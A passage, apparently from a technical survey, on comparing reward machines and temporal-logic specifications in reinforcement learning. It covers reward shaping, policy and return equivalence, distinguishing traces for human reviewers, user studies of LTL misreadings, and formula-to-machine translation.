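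| Machine | Coffee at step 1, office at step 11 | Coffee at step 5, office at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.349 | 0.590 |
| Shaped | 0.349 | 0.590 |
| Split payment | 0.674 | 0.623 |

Under the original machine, the second route has the higher return because it delivers five steps sooner. Splitting the reward makes early coffee valuable in itself, so the first route then has the higher return. All three machines have the same transitions and reach t on the same traces, so comparing only which traces complete the task would find no difference.

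The test for equal returns detects the problem. After {c}, it assigns 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 to the pair (u₁, u₁). The label {} then leads back to the same pair with reward 0 from both machines, which would require a conflicting value of 0.556/0.9 ≈ 0.617. The trace {c} followed by {} forever is therefore a distinguishing trace, with a return of 0 from the original machine and 0.5 from the one with the split payment.

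Lowering the delivery reward cannot repair the edit. To cancel a coffee bonus of 0.5 after d steps, the machine would have to subtract 0.5/0.9ᵈ at delivery, which grows with d. A machine with finitely many states cannot compute this amount for every delay. The penalty of 0.05 per waiting step offsets the bonus gradually.

The same product also shows that, on any infinite trace, the split payment gives a return between 0 and 0.5 higher than the original. A policy that is optimal for the split payment therefore falls at most 0.5 short of the best original return in any environment, and 0.242 short in the two-route example. A checker can find such a range for any two machines by treating labels as actions and computing the largest and smallest discounted sums of ρ₂ − ρ₁.

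### Deciding policy equivalence in a known environment

Two machines that differ in their returns may still have the same optimal policies in a particular finite environment. A checker can decide this as follows:

1. Build the MDP whose states are the reachable triples (s, u, v), with one reward function from each machine.
2. For each reward function, compute the best expected return after each action in each triple.
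3. Compare the sets of optimal actions in every triple.

The machines are policy-equivalent if their sets of optimal actions match everywhere. Linear programming can solve the planning problems for both machines exactly in polynomial time. Value iteration, which improves its estimates step by step, cannot reliably determine whether two actions are exactly tied for best. Such ties matter because every tied action belongs in the optimal set.

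In the three-cell corridor without the second door, the original machine for A and the split payment give these values:

| Cell and machine state | Original: left, right | Split payment: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| start, u₀ | 0.81, 0.9 | 0.855, 0.95 |
| coffee, u₁ | 0.81, 1 | 0.405, 0.5 |
| start, u₁ | 0.81, 0.9 | 0.405, 0.45 |

Moving right is the only optimal action in each row, so the machines are policy-equivalent in the corridor but not in the building with two routes.

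If the old machine's optimal actions are already known, a certificate can replace the second computation. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when some function ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality precisely for the actions that are optimal under R₁. The expectation is over the next state S′. In the corridor, ψ takes the values 0.95, 0.5 and 0.45 from the last column.

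Comparing every reachable triple is stricter than comparing what optimal agents do from the start. An optimal agent never returns to the start carrying coffee, so a disagreement in the last row alone would not affect it, but would affect an agent that slips or explores.

### The order of all policies

Two machines with the same optimal policies can still rank other policies differently. In the corridor, one poor policy leaves the start with probability 0.05 at each step and then delivers the coffee directly. Another takes the coffee immediately, returns to the start and stays there. The original machine gives them expected returns of 0.310 and 0, so it ranks the first policy higher. The machine with the split reward gives them 0.328 and 0.5, so it ranks the second higher, even though that policy never delivers the coffee.

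Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is no accident of the example. Unless an environment has only one state and two actions, it always admits two reward functions with the same optimal policies but different orders of policies. They also showed that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by a combination of three changes:

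- potential shaping;
- multiplication by a positive constant;
- S′-redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on the next state but preserves the expected reward of each action in each state.

For example, S′-redistribution can swap the rewards for the two outcomes of a coffee machine that works half the time. A reward of 1 when it works and 0 when it fails gives the same expected reward for pressing the button as a reward of 0 when it works and 1 when it fails.

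Their work also gives a test for whether two reward functions rank policies in the same order, without finding an optimal policy. For any fixed policy π, the test computes the expected future return V(s) from each state s under each reward function. It then replaces each reward with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s). The two reward functions rank policies in the same order exactly when these new rewards are equal up to a positive factor.

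In the corridor, we can take π to be the policy that always moves right. The results are then 0 for moving right and, for moving left, minus the gap between the two actions in the table. The gaps are 0.09, 0.19 and 0.09 for the original machine, and 0.095, 0.095 and 0.045 for the machine that splits the reward. Multiplying one set of gaps by a constant cannot give the other, so the orders differ. The shaped machine has the same gaps as the original.

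Skalse and Abate turn this comparison into a family of distances called STARC metrics, which scale the results to a common size and measure the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when both rewards give the same ordering of policies. A small distance limits the loss from optimising one reward instead of the other, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. An auditor can therefore measure how much a rewrite changes the reward instead of only accepting or rejecting it, but the measurement applies only to the environment in which it was calculated.

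### Policies as evidence about a machine

Shehab and colleagues (2025) define policy equivalence differently. They study what an observer can learn about a reward machine from optimal behaviour without seeing rewards or machine states. Their agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. This objective has a unique optimal policy.

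The policy depends on machine states that the observer cannot see, so it is expressed as a prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action for every environment state and every feasible sequence of labels leading to that state. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a labelled environment if they induce the same prefix tree policy.

This requirement is stricter than having the same optimal policies for reward alone. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so the agent acts less randomly and the prefix tree policy changes. Potential shaping leaves this policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues found that two reward functions have the same entropy-regularised optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

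A finite part of the infinite prefix tree is enough. Shehab and colleagues show that if each machine has at most u_max states, the policy is needed only for label sequences of length up to |S| · u_max². They prove this by removing loops from longer runs, as in the proof of the product bound for feasible distinguishing traces.

The bound is often far larger than necessary. In a patrol task with 16 environment states and four machine states, the bound is 256, but the learner needed sequences of length only 6 to recover the machine up to renaming of its states.

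In another example, a robot receives a reward of 1 forever after stacking blocks in the right order. If it passes through a bad configuration, it instead receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both final states the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the optimal policy is uniformly random and the observer cannot tell the states apart. When allowed up to four machine states, the learner found more than 1,000 consistent transition structures. When limited to three, it found a machine that explains the same behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that a robot's reward machine has a separate failure state.

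Shehab and colleagues (2026) extend the definition to machines whose labelling functions are unknown and may differ. They replace label sequences with sequences of environment states and prove the same bound. Their combined machine reads a pair of labels at each step, one from each labelling function. An auditor can use the same construction to compare two machines with different vocabularies, as long as both labelling functions are available.

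### Equivalence in every environment

We learn little about other environments by comparing policies in one. Rewarding success and rewarding failure were interchangeable with the unreliable coffee machine, but if someone repairs it so that it works 90% of the time, the first gives an expected reward of 0.9 per press and the second gives 0.1. Skalse and colleagues proved a very general version of this result. For any reward function and two sets of transition probabilities, there is another reward function that is equivalent under the first set but has any desired expected rewards under the second, wherever the two sets differ.

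Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery gridworld, where each move may also carry the agent diagonally. Two reward functions encourage the agent to go right, but once the floor stops being slippery, one still rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. They note that restricting the allowed reward functions can rule out some of these failures. Allowing only simple reward machines is not enough, since labels for a successful and a failed button press reproduce the coffee example.

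Requiring the same optimal policies in every environment leads back to returns. Consider environments in which the agent's first action chooses between two lotteries over traces, and it has no further choices. Machines with the same optimal policies in all these environments must have the same preferences between lotteries. By a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, their returns G₁ and G₂ then satisfy

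G₂ = aG₁ + b

on every trace, for some constants a > 0 and b. Conversely, machines related in this way rank all policies alike in every environment. Skalse and colleagues express the condition in terms of rewards as positive scaling plus potential shaping with the same potential in all initial states, again ignoring unreachable transitions.

The normal form makes this easy to check. A checker shapes each machine with its own b(u), then tests whether one machine's rewards equal the other's times the same positive factor at every reachable pair. The automatically shaped machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues passes this test, with a factor of 1 and a constant difference of 0.9 in the returns, but the split payment fails it.

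The argument works only if we can choose which labels each action produces. Skalse and Abate give an example where we cannot. One reward function gives 1 if a particular action leaves the agent in its current state and 0.5 if it moves the agent to a second state. The other swaps these two rewards, and both give 0 for everything else. For any fixed transition probabilities, each function's return is a positive constant times how often the agent takes that action, so both functions always rank policies the same way. But if the rewards are attached to two labels instead, the functions rank policies differently in any environment where one action produces the first label and another produces the second.

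### Random rewards

Some tasks have random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining agent that finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices fluctuate. On each transition, a stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution, and the environment draws the reward from it.

They call two such machines equivalent in expectation if, for every label sequence, the distributions they output at each step have the same mean. Equivalent machines have the same optimal policy in any given environment. The proof replaces each distribution with its mean, which leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged and turns both machines into output-equivalent ordinary reward machines. A checker can do the same and then run the pair search. It can also apply the test for equal returns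 to the means, which allows for both shaping and noise.

The result covers agents that maximise expected return. A sale that always pays 1 and one that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability are equivalent for these agents, but a risk-averse agent would treat them differently. Noise can also make a machine harder to infer. In the mining task, an existing method for deterministic machines timed out because it kept inferring larger machines to explain the random variation.

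### Which kind of equivalence an auditor should require

Policy equivalence is attractive because an auditor ultimately cares about what the agent does. It accepts every harmless rewrite, whereas output equivalence rejects useful reward shaping and even a change of units. If the environment is fixed and a planner computes an exact optimal policy, the auditor may only need to check that the optimal actions match.

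Skalse and colleagues advise that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies, because practical reinforcement learning algorithms may not find an optimal one. In the corridor example, if training stops early, the split reward may leave an agent that collects coffee and never delivers it, and this agent would score higher than one that delivers late. Potential shaping does not have this problem. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) shows that it preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, provided that all goal states have the same potential.

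Return-equivalent machines can still differ in how well an agent learns from them. With a potential of 1,000 after coffee, the machine for A would give rewards of 900 for the coffee, −100 per waiting step and −999 at delivery. Every return would stay the same, but small errors in the learner's estimates could hide the original reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that their automatic shaping helped tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each state and action, in two gridworlds. It did not help in continuous environments, and it made a hierarchical learner worse in the office gridworld, for reasons they could not determine.

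Well-chosen potentials can make learning much easier. The 2020 robotics paper sets the potential to γ raised to the power of the machine state's distance from the goal. If the agent can reliably trigger every feasible machine transition with one action, the best achievable return under the shaped reward is 0 from every state, and any wrong move immediately earns a negative reward. Requiring output equivalence for the final training reward would rule out this kind of shaping.

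Calling a reward change "shaping" does not show that it is safe. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates potentials on automaton states, which add to a task reward, from methods that replace the task reward with a new one that adapts during training. The proof for fixed potentials does not cover such replacements. Potentials may also depend on more than the machine's state. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the agent has only noisy labels, so it keeps a probability for each machine state and uses the expected potential, which cannot be checked from the machine alone.

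These arguments favour output equivalence for a rewrite that is supposed to change nothing, since the result holds for any discount factor, time limit or learner. For deliberate shaping, it is better to require return equivalence at the training γ, either exact or up to a positive factor and a constant. Matching optimal policies in one environment is not enough to justify approving a reward that engineers will use with an imperfect learner or move from a simulator to a robot.

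Engineers can avoid much of the conflict by storing the task's reward machine and its potentials separately. An auditor then checks the machine for output equivalence, while the training code calculates γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). The remaining checks are that all terminal states have potential 0, that the code uses the same γ for shaping and training, and that it handles time limits correctly.

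## Showing people a trace on which two specifications disagree

When a check finds that two specifications differ, it can return a distinguishing trace such as {o}, {c}. Before approving the change, a reviewer needs to know what happens in that trace, how each version rewards it, and whether the new version is more lenient, stricter or both.

### A readable report for A and C

Suppose a programmer replaces A, F(c ∧ F o), with C, F c ∧ F o. From the trace {o}, {c}, a program could generate this report:

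| Step | What happens | Reward under A | Reward under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reaches the office without coffee | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The agent gets coffee | 0 | 1 (task complete) |

- First difference: step 2. C counts the earlier office visit. Under A, the agent still has to go to the office.
- Effect of the change: some runs that fail under A succeed under C. No run that succeeds under A fails under C.

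The line about the first difference comes from the machine states at the end of the trace. A's machine is in u₁ ("coffee done, office still to do"), and C's is in its terminal state. Progression gives the same information for formulas, since A has become F o ∨ A and C has become true.

The line about the effect requires two searches, one in each direction. Semantic differencing compares software models by the behaviour they allow instead of by their text, and its basic operator is one-directional. In *An Interim Summary on Semantic Model Differencing* (2014), diff(e₁, e₂) is the set of behaviours that e₁ allows and e₂ does not. Replacing A with C only permits more, because diff(C, A) contains the trace {o}, {c} and diff(A, C) is empty. Replacing A with B, F(c ∧ X F o), only forbids more. Reversing the order of the errands, F(o ∧ F c), does both, because it permits the trace {o}, {c}, which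 A forbids, and forbids {c}, {o}, which A permits.

A version that permits more can still give less reward than a stricter one at some steps. On the trace {o}, {c}, {o}, A's machine outputs 0, 0, 1 and C's outputs 0, 1, 0, because C's task is already over at step 3. A report on reward machines should therefore show task completion and rewards separately.

### Choosing which trace to show

A breadth-first search returns a shortest distinguishing trace, which is usually the easiest to read. The search is fast only because each trace has a single run in a reward machine or DFA. *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* (Martens and Groote, 2023) proves that for nondeterministic systems, deciding whether a short distinguishing trace exists is NP-complete. Two states of such a system can also have the same traces without being bisimilar,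 in which case the difference has to be shown with a Hennessy-Milner formula instead of a trace.

Several shortest traces may distinguish two specifications, and some are clearer than others. If decorations are a third proposition, d, then the trace {o}, {c} and the trace {o, d}, {c} both distinguish A from C, but a reader of the second might think the decorations matter. A search that tries labels with fewer propositions first avoids such distractions.

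The shortest trace may also be impossible in the environment. A reviewer who knows that the coffee and the office are on different squares might dismiss the trace {c, o} for A and B as a mistake in the checker. If a model of the environment is available, a feasible trace is better. Feasible traces are often longer because the agent has to walk between the marked squares. The report can replace the steps in between with a line such as "seven steps without an event", but it should keep the number, which matters if the formula uses the next operator or the rewards are discounted.

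Another option is to show the most likely run. Given a policy, a program can assign each step of probability p the length −log p and find the shortest path through the product of the environment and the two machines. The result depends heavily on the policy. In the corridor with two doors, an optimal agent for A never visits the office first, so the difference between A and C never appears in its runs, but an agent trained on C might produce it in every episode. The reviewer should therefore ask for the most likely run of an agent trained on the new version.

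### When one trace is not enough

Suppose the programmer replaces A with D = F c ∧ F o ∧ G ¬d, which drops the required order and forbids decorations. The shortest distinguishing trace is {c, o, d}, which satisfies A but not D and shows only the ban on decorations. A reviewer who had asked for that ban might approve the change without noticing that the order of the errands no longer matters. Also showing a trace that satisfies D but not A solves the problem here, because every such trace has the errands in the wrong order.

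When two changes go in the same direction, one can still hide the other. Listing every distinguishing trace does not solve this, because the list may never end. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (2014) warns that there may be infinitely many such traces. Even A and C differ on every trace that consists of {o}, then any number of empty steps, then {c}.

*Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) sorts the differences into groups and shows one example from each. The method was tested on activity diagrams, which are flowcharts in which some actions can run in parallel. Two versions of a ticket-reservation process differed on 72 traces, which covered every ticket count below 12 and all six orders of three parallel actions. Grouping traces that had the same actions in the same order reduced the 72 examples to 6, and grouping those that had the same set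 of actions in any order reduced them to 1.

Their algorithm moves a whole set of starting states forward together and splits the set only when different next actions are possible, so it does not need to list all the traces first. Grouping by lists loses no information, because every differing trace can be reconstructed from the lists and starting states. Grouping by sets discards the order, so it would be a poor choice for a change like the one from A to F(o ∧ F c) if one summary covered both directions.

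Maoz and colleagues choose to show example traces rather than an exact description of all the differences, such as an automaton that accepts every differing trace. They argue that engineers understand concrete traces more easily, but their evaluation counts traces and does not test readers' understanding.

Differences between reward machines can naturally be grouped by the pair of states and the label at which the rewards first differ. The pair search can find all these groups if it records each difference and continues with the remaining labels. For machines with m and n states and k labels, there are at most m × n × k groups. A and C have only one, in which the first coffee arrives after an office visit. Every disagreement between A and C therefore begins this way, and the report can include this fact.

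The change from A to D gives two groups in the office gridworld, where at most one proposition holds at each step:

- {o}, {c}: D gives the reward although the errands are in the wrong order.
- {c}, {d}, {o}: D withholds the reward because the agent stepped on a decoration.

### Measuring the difference

A distinguishing trace proves that two specifications differ, but not that the difference is large or common. One measure of the difference is the number of traces on which they disagree. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 traces of length 10 over c and o. A and C give different verdicts on 4,097 of them (0.39%), and A and B on 5,120 (0.49%). The second count is slightly larger, but all 5,120 traces contain the label {c, o}, which cannot occur in the office gridworld, so changing A to B has no effect there.

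Weighting each trace by how often it occurs is more informative. For a known environment and policy, a program can compute the probability that an episode contains a disagreement and the average difference in return. Roy and Huang use a sampled version, the fraction of 200 test traces on which two formulas disagree. This estimate can be 0 for formulas that are not equivalent, so a report should also include the distinguishing trace.

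### What people misread in LTL

Studies of how people read LTL suggest that even experts cannot reliably compare the formulas without looking at a trace.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions and answered one another's, which produced material for the later surveys. The other rounds involved 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants in these later rounds judged whether a trace satisfies a formula and translated formulas into English and English into formulas.

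Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 further answers in five surveys of four groups, one of them surveyed before and after a lecture. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both studies. The questions varied between surveys, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Group | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
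|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students (57) | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers (29) | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students thinking aloud (11) | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| LTLf course, 2023 (22) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| LTLf course, 2024 (18) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium on LTLf in AI (24) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL (31) | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture (24) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

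In the first three rows, the trace figures include only the errors that the researchers could classify. In every survey, judging a trace was the easiest of the three tasks and writing a formula was the hardest.

The symposium participants also did small equivalence checks, judging whether equations that hold in LTL, such as ¬X a = X ¬a, still hold in LTLf. 21% of their answers were wrong. Many participants were experts, but they had only 15 minutes in the session and no reminder of the semantics.

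The coffee task has simple examples of several common misreadings. In each row, the trace satisfies either the formula or the misreading, but not both.

| Misreading | Formula | What the reader thinks it means | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until" without a guarantee | ¬o U c | No office before coffee, but coffee may never come | {}, {} |
| Missing "always" | c → F o | Every coffee leads to an office visit | {}, {c} |
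| "Eventually" tied to the first occurrence | F(c ∧ G ¬d) | No decorations from the first coffee onwards | {c}, {d}, {c} |
| "And" read as "and then" | F(c ∧ F o) | The office comes strictly after the coffee | {c, o} |

In the 2022 study, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud misread "until" in this way when translating into English. A missing "always" was the most common error in written formulas. Fifteen students and some of the researchers took "eventually" to refer to the first occurrence, and the same assumption appears in a published robotics paper.

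Such errors can affect a task that has only one version. A checker could compare a formula with its likely misreadings and show the author a trace for each. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, an online teaching tool that does something similar. The tool generates wrong answers by rewriting the correct formula according to known misconceptions, for instance by removing an "always". A learner who picks a wrong answer sees how the two formulas are related and a trace that shows the error. The learner can also step through a trace and see which parts of the formula hold at each point. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" was again the most common error, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers.

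### Whether traces help

The lower error rates for judging traces are only indirect evidence, because they measure how often people misjudge whether a trace satisfies a formula. A reviewer decides whether the agent should succeed on the trace, which requires no knowledge of LTL.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with a tool called PICK. PICK starts with several candidate formulas for one English description and shows the user two traces at a time to accept or reject. If one of the two candidates being compared implies the other, PICK shows a trace that both accept and a trace that only the weaker one accepts. If neither implies the other, it shows one trace that only the first accepts and one that only the second accepts.

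PICK eliminates a candidate formula only after two of the user's classifications contradict it, so a single mistake does not eliminate the right formula. To be selected, a candidate must also accept at least one trace that the user accepted. Otherwise PICK could select a formula merely because the user had rejected all the others. If no candidate remains, PICK reports this to the user.

With PICK, novices did as well on LTL as participants with training in it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the LTL study knew almost no LTL and only classified traces. The candidates were answers people had given in the earlier surveys, so they included realistic mistakes. Participants needed a median of 8 classifications for 3 candidates, 10 for 7 and 13 for 9.

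How a trace is displayed also affects how well people understand it. In the 2022 study, the second round showed traces as plain text, with a set of letters for each step and no sign that the last state repeated forever. Thirteen answers showed clear confusion about this notation. The later rounds used pictures joined by arrows. To avoid such confusion, a report should name events in words and mark any loop.

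Long traces with many propositions remain hard to judge. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) address this by showing traces for fragments of a requirement, which involve fewer variables. Their tool also chooses traces that split the candidate formulas roughly in half, so a user can settle on one of n candidates after about log n traces. This works only if such traces exist. If each candidate accepts a different single trace, rejecting a trace eliminates at most one candidate.

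Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, object that labelling examples is often error-prone, and instead let users choose from a small set of described behaviours. For A and C, a checker could ask the user whether an office visit before the coffee should count. That question covers every disagreement between A and C, while a single trace covers only one, but a person or program has to phrase the question correctly.

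### Learning a formula by asking about traces

Distinguishing traces can also help a person specify a task without writing a formula at all. Roy and Huang's learner finds an LTLf formula by asking a teacher to label traces as acceptable or unacceptable:

1. It asks for labels on ten random traces and generates every formula up to a size limit that agrees with them.
2. It takes a smallest remaining formula as its hypothesis and compares it with another remaining formula.
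3. If the two are equivalent, it discards the other formula without asking anything. Otherwise it asks the teacher to label a distinguishing trace.
4. It deletes every formula that disagrees with the new label, replaces the hypothesis if necessary, and continues until no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis.

Each label eliminates at least one of the two formulas being compared, and usually many others, so a few questions can be enough to choose among as many as 5.1 million generated formulas. Halving that number repeatedly leaves a single formula after 23 steps.

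Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, 20 with unrestricted traces and 16 in the four standard environments, with five runs each. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every remaining formula, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. In the environments, equivalence covered only feasible traces. The learner needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted traces and 12.5 in the environments, including the initial ten. The average rose from 10.6 labels for the smallest targets to 20.9 for targets of size 7, and the longest run took 32 labels.

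The order in which the learner compared formulas changed these averages by at most 3%. Order mattered much more when the learner compared only three formulas before deciding whether to stop. With unrestricted traces, choosing the formulas most similar to the hypothesis succeeded in only 64 of 100 runs, because the three were often different ways of writing the hypothesis. Choosing the least similar formulas succeeded in all 100.

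The teacher can also give hints. A general hint names a type of problem, such as events in the wrong order. A specific hint states a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". The learner can use general hints to decide which formulas to compare first or to search only formulas that fit the hint. Roy and Huang call these two uses ranking and pruning.

| Hints | Labels, unrestricted traces | Labels, environments | Successful runs |
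|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 12.5 | 100/100 and 80/80 |
| Correct general hints, ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100/100 and 80/80 |
| Correct general hints, pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 | 100/100 and 80/80 |
| Incorrect general hints, ranking | 15.7 | 12.6 | 100/100 and 80/80 |
| Incorrect general hints, pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 | 74/100 and 43/80 |

Correct specific hints reduced the number of labels by about 12% with unrestricted traces and 13% in environments. Incorrect ones lowered success with unrestricted traces to 58 of 100 runs. The learner prunes formulas that don't fit the hint and widens its search only if none of the remaining formulas agrees with the labels. With a wrong hint, it can therefore settle on a wrong formula after fewer questions than usual, which makes the run look efficient.

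*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes an earlier interactive learner of this kind, LTLTalk, which starts from one example trace and an English description of a robot's task. A solver generates candidate formulas, and the user judges behaviours that distinguish them. According to Mendoza and colleagues, LTLTalk compares the two candidates that a language-processing model ranks as most likely, so n candidates may require n − 1 traces. Roy and Huang point out that LTLTalk computes a small set of candidates once and does not extend it as new labels arrive. If the intended formula is missing from that set, the user's answers cannot recover it. Roy and Huang's own learner keeps every consistent formula up to a size limit, but in their experiments they set that limit just above the target formula's size,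 which a real user would not know.

A more serious limitation is that Roy and Huang's teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula and selected the hints. It made none of the errors a person might make by misreading a trace, getting tired or changing their mind. Because the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with a label, one wrong label permanently removes the correct formula. If a person mislabelled 5% of traces independently, the chance of 16 correct labels in a row would be 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. Roy and Huang leave tests with human users and noisy labels to future work. PICK's rule of two contradictions would be one way to tolerate an occasional mistake, but it would require more questions.

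## Validating translations between formulas, automata and reward machines

Training code usually needs a reward machine, so a program has to translate the agreed formula into one. An error in the translation changes the task. To catch such errors, a checker has to compare a formula, which is true or false of a whole trace, with a reward machine, which outputs a number at every step.

### From a formula to a reward machine

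Camacho and colleagues start with a list of pairs (r : φ), each made up of a reward and a formula. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards whose formulas the history so far satisfies. The translation has two steps:

1. Translate each formula into a DFA.
2. Run all the DFAs in step as a single machine. When it reads a label, it outputs the sum of the rewards for those DFAs that the label takes to an accepting state.

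The method works for any language whose formulas can be translated into DFAs, including LTLf, LDLf, regular expressions and co-safe LTL (for which the DFA recognises good prefixes). It is correct because each DFA is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies its formula. The number of states in the combined machine is at most the product of the numbers of states in the DFAs.

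For example, the pairs (1 : F c) and (2 : G ¬d) reward getting coffee and avoiding decorations. Each formula has a two-state DFA, so the machine has four states. The agent receives 2 per step at first and 3 per step once it has coffee. After stepping on a decoration, it receives 1 per step with coffee and 0 without.

The combined machine is often larger than necessary. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues show in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* that minimising it can save exponentially many states if only the total reward matters, not which formula produced it. For example, with the pairs (1 : F c) and (1 : G ¬c), exactly one formula is true at every step, so the total is always 1 and one state is enough.

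Other translations end the task when the agent succeeds. For example, the machines in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) can give a reward of 1 and terminate when the agent has reached a series of objects in the right order.

### Comparing verdicts with rewards

A formula has a truth value on every finite prefix of a trace, so it also produces one verdict per step. A reward rule turns these verdicts into rewards. Of the two rules described so far, the one from Camacho and colleagues gives a reward at every step where the formula is satisfied, while the one in the machines for A, B and C gives a reward only at the first such step. A third rule gives a reward at the end of the episode if the whole trace satisfies the formula, so it needs a signal that the episode has ended.

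Once the rule is fixed, a checker can compare a machine with its formula by searching pairs of a machine state and a progressed formula, which states what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The table shows this check for A = F(c ∧ F o) and its machine, under the rule that gives the reward once. Each cell lists the machine's reward, the reward required by the rule and the next pair.

| Pair | {} | {c} | {o} | {c, o} |
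|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u₀, A) | 0, 0; same pair | 0, 0; (u₁, F o ∨ A) | 0, 0; same pair | 1, 1; (t, true) |
| (u₁, F o ∨ A) | 0, 0; same pair | 0, 0; same pair | 1, 1; (t, true) | 1, 1; (t, true) |

At (t, true) the agent has already received its reward, so the rule requires 0 from then on, and the machine gives 0. The machine is therefore correct on every trace. Under the rule that rewards every satisfying step, the same search finds a difference on the trace {c, o}, {}.

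Giving the reward only once works for A, which stays true after it becomes true, but not for G ¬d. That formula is already true after one step without a decoration, so the agent would receive its reward immediately and could then step on decorations freely. De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish formulas that are permanently true, whatever happens next, from those that are only temporarily true. Their machines can track this distinction without extra overhead. A translator that ends the task at the first success could use it to warn the person who wrote the formula when a later step might still violate it.

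Formulas that are not language-equivalent can also produce the same reward machine if the reward is given only the first time the formula is satisfied. For example, F c and F(c ∧ ¬X true), "coffee at the last step", are not language-equivalent, but both first become true when the agent first gets coffee, so they produce the same machine. If the reward is given at every satisfying step, two machines are output-equivalent exactly when their formulas agree on all non-empty traces.

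Translation can also introduce timing errors. A Moore machine attaches outputs to states, so it produces one output before it reads any label. If a program copies these outputs into a reward machine without dropping the first, every reward arrives one step late. The pair search finds this fault on the one-step trace {c, o}.

### From a reward machine to a formula

Translating a reward machine into formulas is useful when a learner has inferred the machine and an auditor wants to read it as a formula. For each non-zero reward r, the traces after which a simple reward machine outputs r form a regular language. If the logic can express these languages, the machine is equivalent to a list of pairs (r : φ), one for each non-zero reward value.

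LDLf can express every regular language, but LTLf can express only the star-free ones, which have regular expressions that use union, concatenation and complement but no repetition. A regular language is star-free exactly when its minimal DFA is counter-free. *Specifying Robustness* (2013) defines an automaton as counter-free if, whenever reading a word u several times in a row leads from a state back to itself, reading u once does too.

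A machine that rewards every second coffee fails this test. Reading {c} twice takes it back to its initial state, but reading {c} once does not. A short proof shows why no LTLf formula can replace it. Consider traces made up of k steps, all labelled {c}. A formula with n next operators has the same truth value on all such traces with k > n:

- A proposition has the same value on all of them, and combining formulas with ¬, ∧ or ∨ keeps the values constant.
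- X φ has the value that φ has on a trace one step shorter, so each next operator delays the point at which the value settles by at most one step.
- For φ U ψ, both parts have settled once k > n. If ψ is true, so is φ U ψ. If both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value on k steps as on k − 1, so it never changes.

No formula can express "an even number of coffees", because it would have to keep alternating between true and false as the number of coffees k grows. Adding {} forever after the coffees gives the same result for LTL over infinite traces.

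The test for counters needs the minimal DFA. The machine described earlier gives a reward whenever the label contains o, but its ring of nine interchangeable states makes it appear to count to nine. Minimising it removes the ring and leaves a language that LTLf can express.

The payment rule matters in this direction too. The machine for A gives its reward only once, so the traces after which it outputs 1 are not all the traces that satisfy A. They satisfy

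¬c U (c ∧ (¬o U (o ∧ ¬X true))),

which means that the trace ends at the first office visit at or after the first coffee. A translator that assumes payment at every satisfying step would return this formula instead of A, and it would be correct under that assumption.

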